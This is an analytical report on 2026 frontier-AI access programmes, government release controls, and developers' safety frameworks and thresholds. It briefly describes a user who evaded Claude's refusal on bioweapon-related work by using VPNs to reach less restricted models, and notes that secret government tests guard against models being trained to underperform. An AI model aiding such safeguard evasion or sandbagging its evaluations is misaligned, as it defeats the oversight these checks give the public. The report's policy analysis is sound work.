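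### Access for biologists

The public Fable models block most biology research, so for a time professional biologists and chemists were left with the less capable Opus models. Anthropic said then that it was working with the US government on a programme that would let life scientists use Mythos. Vetted life scientists can now apply for Mythos 5.2 through that programme, the Life Sciences Verification Program.

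OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. OpenAI then considers their biosafety and security controls, among other things, but even an excellent laboratory can't get in without an agreement. Requiring an agreement seems to have more to do with commercial convenience than with danger, although it does give OpenAI some legal power over the user.

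Identity is hard to use as a test for access in biology because the users who raise concern may be real scientists. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes five cases from late 2025 to mid-2026. In one, a user at a military research institute asked for help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. When Claude refused, the user tried to reach less restricted models through VPNs, which disguise where a connection comes from. Anthropic says intent is hard to judge because vaccine research often uses the same methods as weapons work.

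A check of passports and degrees could have confirmed that such a user was a scientist, but not that the project was acceptable. The user's employer was informative, and so was the attempt to get round the refusal, which an application form would not have revealed. Anthropic also moved some suspicious accounts to older, weaker models instead of banning them, and a gatekeeper that is unsure about someone can do the same.

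### What the checks measure

| Programme | What a pass unlocks | Who may apply | What the decision rests on | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Defensive work with Mythos and other models | Organisations and individuals | Identity, type of work, login security | Public models |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorised attacks, for up to 75 users | Organisations | Professional record, security controls | Defense Access, if qualified |
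| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Fewest blocks, for up to 25 users | Organisations that test critical systems | Authorisation, need, review with the US government | A lower tier, if qualified |
| Anthropic, life sciences | Biology research with Mythos | Life scientists | Vetting | Public models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Fewer refusals on some models | Individuals, companies, governments | Identity, purpose, risk, benefit to security | Standard safeguards |
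| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Fewer refusals on the newest models, plus a cyber model | Businesses and enterprises | The same factors | Blue, if qualified |
| OpenAI, life sciences | Less restricted services | Institutions with a service agreement | Biosafety and security controls | Standard safeguards |

None of these programmes uses a measured probability of misuse to decide who gets access. To estimate that probability, a company would need to know at least what share of applicants intend harm and how many of those pass the checks.

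Suppose one applicant in 1,000 is malicious, and the checks approve 95% of honest applicants and 20% of malicious ones. About one approved applicant in 4,750 would then be malicious. Under the cost-benefit rule, admitting the approved applicants is worthwhile as long as the harm from admitting a malicious one is less than about 4,750 times the benefit of admitting an honest one. If one applicant in 100 is malicious, this limit falls to about 470 times. The same checks could therefore be strict enough for one group of applicants and too lenient for another.

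Neither company's help page gives these numbers. The share of malicious applicants is hard to find out because the successful ones hide their intentions. A company could measure the pass rate more easily by hiring people to submit false applications, with borrowed certificates or a newly bought shell company, and counting how many its reviewers approve. Banks and airports test their own checks in a similar way.

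Identity checks are still useful without such figures. A criminal who has to show a passport and a company registration leaves a trail, and the provider can ban the person instead of an email address. The checks are least useful against a state, which can supply real passports, real companies and qualified employees.

### How access to Mythos widened

Anthropic gave companies including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft access to Mythos Preview when it introduced the model in April 2026 (Nolan, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, 2026). In June it added 150 organisations from sectors such as power, water and healthcare (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*, 2026). The new members were in more than fifteen countries and had to meet security criteria that Anthropic set.

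In August, Anthropic put Mythos 5 into Claude Security, a product that scans customers' code for vulnerabilities and tracks whether they get fixed. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also said that partners' defensive tools would soon include the model. Companies on Anthropic's enterprise plan can now use Mythos 5.2 in Claude Security without joining the verification programme. Because the limit is on what the product does, Anthropic needs to know much less about each customer.

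The October expansion opened Mythos to individuals. Defense Access is available even on Pro, a paid plan for individuals, with Mythos usage charged separately. In April, a company had to be on a list of about 50 to get access. By November, a freelance researcher with a passport and a convincing account of their work could hope for an answer in two days. If approved, the freelancer would get Mythos with many of its blocks still on, but access still widened considerably in seven months.

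Anthropic also loosened the public version. Blocks fell 55% from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, with cyber blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%, according to Help Net Security. If these were the only two categories, about three-quarters of the blocks on Fable 5.1 were for cybersecurity. When a request is still blocked, an older Opus model answers it instead.

### The evidence that risk had not risen

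Anthropic's main evidence for the October expansion was the test of Opus 5.5 on simulated cyber operations. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports that the results made Anthropic confident it could safely share advanced cyber skills with more defenders.

The results support this best for users outside the programme. None of the 50 attempts there succeeded, though that is still compatible with a true success rate of up to 6%. For Defense Access, four of the 50 attempts (8%) succeeded. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance, an attacker who made ten would succeed at least once 57% of the time. That assumption may be wrong, because the four successes may all have come from one or two easy tasks. An attacker who kept trying would also trigger many blocks, which Anthropic could notice if it kept the data and someone reviewed it.

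Red Team Access relies on vetting and monitoring, which the test didn't cover. Anthropic also can't count on the model itself to refuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that when researchers tested models as agents without the extra safeguards used in production, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested. It also helped with legitimate security work more often than any other. Its readiness to comply makes it useful to honest testers, but also makes vetting more important.

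The evidence for Fable 5.2 was thinner. Anthropic said that the safeguards were as robust as before. This could well be true, since many of the earlier blocks may have been mistakes, but a fall in the number of blocks doesn't show it. Suppose the old filter blocked 1,000 requests, of which 980 were harmless and 20 were harmful. A new filter with 55% fewer blocks would stop 450 of them. It might release 550 harmless requests and still stop all 20 harmful ones, or it might release 540 harmless requests and ten harmful ones, which is half of the harmful requests. To show which of these happened, Anthropic would have to publish how many known harmful requests each version stopped when tested on the same set.

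Anthropic had much better evidence of benefits. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found 5,500 more by October. Over 33,000 of them, about a quarter, were rated critical or high severity. The partners' figures came from 33 reports, and partners classified their findings in different ways. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher because the survey covered only some of the partners. That is plausible, though partners with the most to report may have been the most likely to respond.

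Vulnerabilities still have to be fixed after they are found. Two days after expanding the programme, Anthropic acknowledged that the work under Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. The company had shown that *B*, the benefit of admitting an honest defender in the cost-benefit rule, was large. A large *B* can justify accepting more risk, but it does not show that the risk stayed the same. Only the tier tests gave any measured support for that claim.

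### Executive Order 14409

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, determines the threshold above which a model is a *covered frontier model*. The threshold is therefore based on capability, as in most developers' own safety frameworks, but only on cyber capability. A model that was unusually dangerous in biology but ordinary at hacking would not qualify.

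The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. The developer can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other *trusted partners*, and can work with the government to choose those partners. The partners get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

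The government's 30 days come before the release to partners, and the order does not specify how long partners should have the model before the public gets it. A participating developer could give the government the full 30 days, give partners another 60, release the model to the public after 90 days, and still follow the order. Each extra week gives defenders more time to fix their systems but costs the developer a week of sales.

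The order also says that nothing in this section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for AI models. Agencies therefore can't use this section as the legal basis for such a requirement, but the order doesn't promise that the government will never block a release. Another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, including export controls.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies ways the voluntary scheme could miss dangerous models. Major developers might decline to take part, the government might define covered models too narrowly, or 30 days might be too short to find the risks. The order itself doesn't define a covered frontier model, and it provides no new money. Collecting sensitive model details in federal systems would also give hackers another target.

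### The June restrictions

Later in June, the Commerce Department issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from everyone. The department relied on export controls, so the licensing clause in the executive order did not block it. The effect on Anthropic's customers was the same as if the models had lost a licence.

The government lifted the restrictions after a few weeks, although Mythos 5 remained available only to approved US organisations, according to ERP Today's *life sciences AI*. The public could again use Fable 5, the version with full safeguards, regardless of nationality, but nationality still affected access to Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards.

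OpenAI had a milder version of the same experience. Fortune (2026) reported that, at the administration's request, the company first released GPT-5.6 as a preview to selected partners that the government had approved, and planned wider access in the following weeks. This resembled the executive order's system of early access for trusted partners, but the government was approving partners more than a month before the agencies' 1 August deadline for designing that system.

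A developer in OpenAI's position could, at least on paper, decline such a request, but it would know that the government had just made a competitor withdraw its two best models. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how the action against Anthropic affects companies' compliance with the voluntary scheme. The action probably makes them more willing to take part, which improves coverage, but participation under that pressure isn't voluntary in the ordinary sense.

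The dispute also had a political background. Anthropic had argued with the Pentagon for months over limits on military use of its models, and in March the Defense Department declared the company a supply-chain risk. Fortune describes the June restrictions as the latest clash between the two. This history does not show that officials acted for political reasons, and Mythos 5 was powerful enough to raise security concerns. But there was no published test that Mythos 5 had failed, so Anthropic's defenders and critics could each assume the motive they preferred.

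After the ban, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a shared scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards. According to ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*, one aim is to help companies and governments decide when to restrict access. If they agreed on the scale in advance, they could base a restriction on what a jailbreak lets people do and lift the restriction once the jailbreak was fixed.

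### How much needs to be secret

There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. If the NSA published its hacking tasks, a developer could train a model to underperform on them and stay below the threshold. The tasks might also reveal which weaknesses American agencies know about. Even publishing the exact threshold could help a developer aim just below it, as Nvidia did with export limits when it designed the H20 chip.

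The case for hiding the names of partners is weaker. A list of partners would help thieves who want to steal a restricted model, particularly if some partners are small utilities with poor security. But Anthropic named several large participants when it started Glasswing, and thieves could guess that Microsoft has early access without a government list. The government could name the large companies and, for the rest, publish only the number of partners by sector and country.

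The rules for choosing partners have the least reason to be secret. A requirement that partners operate critical infrastructure, check their employees and report thefts within a day would not teach anyone how to attack a power grid. Publishing such rules would let organisations prepare, and would let outsiders check whether companies with political connections in Washington are favoured over similar companies without them. The order doesn't require the agencies to publish the rules, the framework or the partners' names.

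### Criteria, deadlines, reasons and appeals

People who are refused something important usually want to know what the rules were, how long a decision should take, why they were refused, and who can correct a mistake. The company programmes and the executive order provide this information unevenly.

| Rule | Published criteria | Time limit | Reasons for a refusal | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's cyber tiers | Detailed, but meeting them guarantees nothing | Targets of two days and two weeks, none for Specialized Access | Not promised | None mentioned, but applicants can reapply after seven days |
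| OpenAI's Daybreak | General factors | None given | Not promised | None mentioned |
| Trusted partners under Order 14409 | None in the order | None for choosing partners | Not required | None, and the order creates no right to sue |

Anthropic's approach is best, mainly because its criteria are specific enough for a firm to work towards. A company that lacks the right certificates can have two employees get them. Daybreak applicants can describe their work as well as possible, but they can't tell from OpenAI's general factors what would be enough.

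Reapplying after a week is quick and easy, and will often be more useful than a formal appeal when the problem is a missing document or a broken link. It helps much less if the reviewer misunderstood the evidence, because the applicant doesn't know what to correct and the same team may misunderstand it again. Easy retries also help dishonest applicants. If each application had an independent 5% chance of fooling the reviewers, a dishonest applicant would have a 40% chance of getting in after ten applications, which could take little more than two months. Anthropic can reduce this risk by comparing each new application with the old ones and looking closely at suspiciously convenient changes in the evidence.

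Companies have a fair reason to be vague about some refusals, because telling a suspected criminal which address or certificate gave him away would help him avoid detection next time. But most refusals probably don't involve such suspicion. A company could give each rejected applicant a reason from a short list, such as unproven identity, insufficient experience, inadequate security, or a security concern it can't discuss. Applicants in the last group would learn little, but they could still ask for a different reviewer to look at the file.

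Users whose access is withdrawn need more protection than applicants who are refused. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. It needs to be able to do this at once when someone may be attacking a hospital, but it doesn't need to cut off a legitimate security team for weeks because a filter misread a simulated attack. It could suspend access immediately and have a person review the case within two working days, which is no longer than it aims to take to process a new application for Defense Access.

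When selecting trusted partners, the government could publish its criteria and a deadline while keeping the tests and the threshold classified. An official with the necessary clearance who had no part in the original choice could hear appeals in private. The order disclaims legal rights, so a refused organisation can't rely on it in court to demand any of these measures. They would be available only if agencies offered them voluntarily or Congress required them.

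## Deciding whether a model may be released

In the United States, the developer usually decides for itself whether to release a model, under a *safety framework*, a policy that it writes and can change. The same company therefore builds the model, sets the risk threshold, runs most of the tests and decides whether the model passes.

### Three thresholds compared

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
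|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3, September 2025 |
| Example of a threshold | AI doubles the pace of AI progress | "Critical" ability in cyber attacks | First critical level for cyber attacks |
| Evidence | Trends in capability scores, forecasts | Internal tests, experts' assessments | Early-warning tests with alarms set below the threshold |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Google's internal review bodies |
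| Consequence | More security, monitoring and reporting | No further development without adequate safeguards | No release until reviewers accept a safety argument |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a threshold for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic's models would cross it if they could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. They would also cross it if Anthropic observed or expected "double the rate of progress" in AI capabilities, provided that AI's contribution to research plausibly explained much of the doubling and the trend seemed likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

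In the policy's example, compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two normal years produce an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so doubling the pace means achieving that gain in one year.

If Anthropic crosses this threshold, it has to pursue ambitious security research, keep central logs of all critical AI development, and use AI to search those logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also has to test its models' tendencies systematically and publish risk reports with outside review. Like the compute thresholds in California and the EU, this threshold triggers duties, but it does not oblige Anthropic to withhold a model.

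OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes closer to one. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI is then meant to halt further development until it has specified good enough safeguards. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

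In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after several days of test results and expert assessments, the company could not rule out abilities at the Critical level in Astra, an unreleased model. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the evidence as preliminary and said it had made work on monitoring and containment during training more urgent. Customers were using Astra models by the autumn.

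OpenAI's "cannot rule out" standard is cautious because it would call for precautions even when the evidence is inconclusive. Anthropic's research threshold would not, because Anthropic considers it met only if the company determines that the pace has doubled or will double.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its thresholds critical capability levels. A model reaches the first one for cyber attacks if it helps attackers enough to cause severe additional expected harm. The company sets its test alarms below that level, which should give it time to prepare safeguards before a model reaches it. This resembles the safety margin that laboratories use, although the framework doesn't fix its size.

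### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic's policy used to set firm conditions for releasing a model. In the first version, from 2023, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 2.2, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, allowed the company to deploy or even store a model if the model was far enough below the relevant threshold or the required safeguards were ready.

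Version 3.0 replaced that rule in February 2026. Anthropic now separates its own commitments, which apply whatever its rivals do, from its recommendations for the whole industry, and most of the stricter requirements are now recommendations. The company argues that if a careful developer pauses alone, careless ones may take the lead, which could make the world less safe. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reports that the company also said government action on AI safety had been slow and that policymakers had come to favour competitiveness.

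Critics see the change as a broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi credits Anthropic with admitting in advance that it would not keep its earlier commitments, but argues that people had relied on them and that future agreements between laboratories and governments will now be harder. Holden Karnofsky, who pushed for the rewrite inside Anthropic, thinks the mistake was making such specific commitments in the first place.

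Both could be right. A company may have good reasons to abandon a promise it should never have made, but others will still trust its next promise less.

| Anthropic's version | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full tests every six months, up from three | Looser |
| 2.0 | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Tighter |
| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes | Tighter |
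| 2.1 | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Looser |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No general commitment to pause | Looser |
| 3.0 | Regular risk reports and public safety goals | Tighter |
| 3.1, April 2026 | "Double" means the pace of progress, not researchers' productivity | Reworded, with a higher bar |
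| 3.2, April 2026 | An independent trust can demand outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Tighter |
| 3.3, May 2026 | New definition of help with novel biological and chemical weapons | Reworded |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Research threshold not met if AI only offsets a slowdown | Reworded, with a higher bar |
| 3.4 | Unredacted reports go to at least 200 employees, not all regular staff | Looser |
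| 3.4 | Anthropic must disclose that it has redacted a public report | Tighter |

Since 2024, Anthropic has mostly loosened its commitments about what it will not do and tightened those about what it will disclose. Disclosure has value, but it protects the public only if someone who reads the reports can act on them.

Some of the looser rules have reasonable explanations. Anthropic (2026) explained that it doubled the interval between tests, from three months to six, because the shorter interval had forced its teams to rush. It had also just missed the old deadline by three days. That delay was harmless, and waiting longer for a better test may well be worthwhile.

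### If a rival is less careful

An appendix to Anthropic's current policy describes two cases in which the company will still delay a model on safety grounds. In the first, Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the research threshold, and the company has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

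One careless rival close behind Anthropic is enough to remove both obligations. Uncertainty is also enough, because Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its rivals, and companies know little about one another's unreleased models. A stricter clause would reverse the burden of proof and require a delay unless Anthropic had clear evidence that a careless rival was close.

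The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a rival had already released a comparable or better one. The appendix is broader because it doesn't require a rival to have released anything. But Anthropic adds that it remains free to pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider doing so.

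If a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the independent trust in the table, must approve the risk report. Anthropic must then explain in the report what it knows about its competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation. It must also acknowledge a high absolute risk, even if its own marginal contribution is small.

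*OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that OpenAI's rival clause, from April 2025, applies only after another developer has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Outsiders can observe a release, so the clause is harder to invoke on a guess than Anthropic's exceptions. Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its framework that its decision to adopt its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. If each company waits for the others to be careful first, the frameworks guarantee little.

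### Revisions close to a decision

OpenAI published its current framework on 15 April 2025 and released two new models, o3 and o4-mini, the next day. These were the first models it assessed under the new rules, which no longer tracked persuasion because OpenAI argued that it did not fit the criteria for severe harm. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the changes as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most, with stronger requirements for reducing them.

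thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing, since OpenAI's own earlier definition of Critical persuasion was content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief. A review on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, was more mixed. It praised the clearer structure and the attention to misaligned models inside the company, but judged that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. Five months later Google DeepMind went in the opposite direction from OpenAI and added a threshold for harmful manipulation. Two leading developers therefore disagree about whether the danger belongs in a framework at all.

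On 14 May 2025, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard must protect against. It first deployed models under that standard the same month. It argued, plausibly, that biological misuse is more likely to come from many users getting round a model's safeguards than from the few employees able to steal a model. But when a company relaxes a standard just as it has to meet it, outsiders can't easily tell whether the risk justified the change or the company wasn't ready to meet the stricter version.

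On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and needed more subjective judgements than it would like. The old policy required stronger safeguards for a model too close to a threshold, and version 3.0 removed that requirement. A full rewrite takes longer than two weeks, so the Opus 4.6 assessment can't have prompted it, although the growing difficulty of such assessments may have.

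Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, a week before the cut-off date for Anthropic's August risk report. It clarified that the threshold is not met if AI contributes a great deal to research but overall progress doesn't speed up. For example, suppose progress would have slowed to half its normal pace without AI, and AI brings it back to normal. AI has then doubled the pace compared with a world without it, but the threshold is still not met. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might continue instead of accelerating. The change may not have affected the August result, because Anthropic's pace was increasing.

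### Scoring the frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the French organisation SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. The researchers scored each company on every criterion, and recorded supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement with each score.

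Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the total for an imaginary company that matched the best existing score on every criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

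A typical company could raise its governance score a great deal by copying its rivals, for instance by appointing an executive responsible for risk or involving internal auditors, neither of which needs new science. Even the best existing practice scores only 39% on analysing risks. Copying would not fix companies' definitions of how much risk they would tolerate, because no company has a good one. Every company scored below 25% on this, and vague words such as "severe" and "acceptable" were common.

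The scores have limits, some of which the researchers acknowledge. They measure whether a company has made a written commitment, not whether the commitment is good or the company keeps it. SaferAI also helped write the standard it used to grade the companies, and a group that cared less about formal risk management might have ranked them differently. Anthropic's 34% predates version 3.0, so it includes credit for commitments the company has since dropped and none for its newer reporting duties.

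Practice can differ from written policy. Anthropic first deployed models with special filters against biological weapons in May 2025. For about eleven months it did not run these filters on its contractors' conversations, which numbered about 133 million, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August report, which is one reason to require such reports.

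Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks work better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account. California's SB 53 may do little to change this. A large developer can be liable for up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework, but for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the level at which this liability begins, that is 0.2% of revenue. It is also unclear what would count as a violation.

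Companies have some control over which of their policy documents the law applies to. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53, and OpenAI published one in May 2026 covering California and the EU. In thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin objects that Anthropic's legal framework has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Without such provisions, a company could revise its voluntary policy on internal use, where AI-accelerated research takes place, with little legal consequence.

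### Anthropic's research threshold in 2026

The best-documented threshold decision of 2026 concerned Anthropic's research. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, by the evaluator METR, had already concluded that the company's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low.

In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR, which had access to the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's own figures (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Anthropic's statement was accurate, but readers could not tell from it how close the factor was to 2.

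METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

METR's wider study found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The interval includes 2, so the data don't show whether the rate had at least doubled. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most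 of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the attribution.

Employees also told METR that, on average, they were about 12 times as productive with the best internal model as they would have been without AI. Such self-reports are unreliable, and METR gathered these through informal polls and interviews, but they show how much the wording of a threshold matters. Version 3.0 could refer to either researchers' productivity or the pace of progress, and in April Anthropic chose the second reading. Under the first reading, the company would have crossed the threshold even if its employees had overstated their gains sixfold.

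Anthropic's view changed quickly in the autumn, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. In its first filing, on 26 October, it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it admitted that this had already happened, and said it might "imminently" meet the threshold. In a third filing, on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on expectations and the overall pace rather than on current models. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

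Acting on a forecast makes sense because benchmark trends show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. Suppose the pace of progress doubles on 1 January and a company needs six months of results to be sure. By July, it has made a year of progress at the old pace without any new precautions. But a forecast is harder to check than a measurement, and Anthropic has not published which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

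It is also unclear what the decision changed. Some of the required work was already under way, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished a related goal, an automated system for finding ways round its biological safeguards, on 6 October. The policy requires an outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that crosses the research threshold. But Anthropic met the threshold because of its overall pace and models it hasn't built yet, so it could argue that no existing model counts. In the November filing, the company said only that it was "evaluating the implications".

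### The six-week training delay

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said that no safety incident had prompted the delay and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic moved staff to security work during the delay and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The company also paused general releases of new frontier models.

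The policy did not require the delay, so the delay is evidence of what Anthropic was willing to do voluntarily, not of what its threshold can require. The delay probably had a commercial cost for a newly listed company, and it led to at least one concrete benefit, the security fixes.

The six-week delay probably had little effect on the wider race, because it held back one stage of work on one model at one company. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to make them safer. Six weeks is far less than that, and a delay at one company can't provide that much time, which is one reason Amodei wants rules that apply to all companies.

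### A speed limit in law

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes federal legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. Companies could no longer drop these requirements by editing their own policies. States could go further than the federal rules in most areas, and developers would remain liable for harm even if they had complied with the rules.

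Amodei suggests that developers limit self-improvement by waiting 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model to improve future ones. Anthropic is starting with 14 days and may lengthen the wait.

METR's account of Anthropic's internal models gives a rough idea of how much the length of the wait matters. Anthropic finished training one model in July, another in August or September, and a third in September or October. With a 60-day wait after training, the July model could not have helped with capability research until about September, when its successor was finished or nearly so. With a 14-day wait, it could have started in July or August. The 60-day wait would thus have kept each model from doing much to build the next one, while the 14-day wait would have left most of that time available. Researchers could still have used older models, so even a 90-day wait would slow AI-assisted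 development without stopping it.

The rules would need to define carefully when the waiting period starts. A company could use a nearly finished version of a model for research and start the wait only when it declared the model complete. It could also call an improved model an update to an old one to avoid a new wait. A regulator could prevent both by starting a new wait whenever a version scored above a set level on an agreed test.

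People who want AI development to stop consider all of this too weak. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a researcher on OpenAI's board who was speaking for himself, sees a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. He wants a pause until alignment and security are much better, according to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. If he is right about the timing, companies that wait two or three months between model generations might still build dangerous systems before they know how to control them.

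Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, does not want to lose the benefits, and believes that developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi replies that Amodei doesn't explain why he is confident that developers can build it safely, or how Anthropic would find out if that was wrong. thezvi also wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country and company. That question matters because such a pause, if others could verify it, would remove his worry about authoritarian states but not his objection about lost benefits.

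thezvi supports requiring risk assessments but doubts that they would constrain an unwilling company. Somebody has to decide what an assessment must contain and whether it is good enough, and a developer could comply with the form while avoiding the substance. A law with a mandatory threshold would therefore need to name an authority that can reject an assessment and hold back the model. Without one, it would put today's frameworks into law along with their main weakness.

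Other critics worry that safety rules protect the companies that are already ahead. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of seeking regulation for this reason, and David Sacks objected similarly to a lower compute threshold. The concern is strongest for fixed costs. If audits and evaluators cost $10 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales and 20% for one with $50 million. Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens, but a complete exemption would miss a small company that trained a dangerous model efficiently. A government could instead pay for the tests of small developers whose models scored highly.

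The waiting period is less open to this objection. It would most slow the developers whose new models contribute most to research, probably the leaders. A company catching up could keep using older models, including its rivals' public ones, while the leader's newest model was held for 60 or 90 days. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI all supported Amodei's September call for a slowdown, while Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it. The leading developers' support for a slowdown in general does not show that they would accept a rule that narrowed their lead.

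## Auditing the measurements and the decisions

An access gate can fail in four ways. Someone may mismeasure the risk parameter, the applicant's safeguards may not work as described, the gatekeeper may misapply its own rule, or an admitted user may break its promises. Auditing one of these rarely exposes errors in the others, so each needs its own records.

| What the audit examines | Records needed | Signs that something is wrong |
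|---|---|---|
| The measurement | Every test attempt, the exact model version, the tools, prompts and scoring rules | Results clustered just inside the limit, missing attempts, a worse result on an independent re-test |
| The applicant's controls | Logs of what each filter checked, lists of people with access, incident reports | Traffic that no filter saw, a control that never stops anything |
| The decision to admit | The rule in force that day, the evidence, the reasons, any exceptions | Different answers for similar applicants, new wording just before a close case |
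| Use after admission | Usage logs, user lists, chip locations, customer records | Activity that doesn't fit the declared purpose or the number of approved users |

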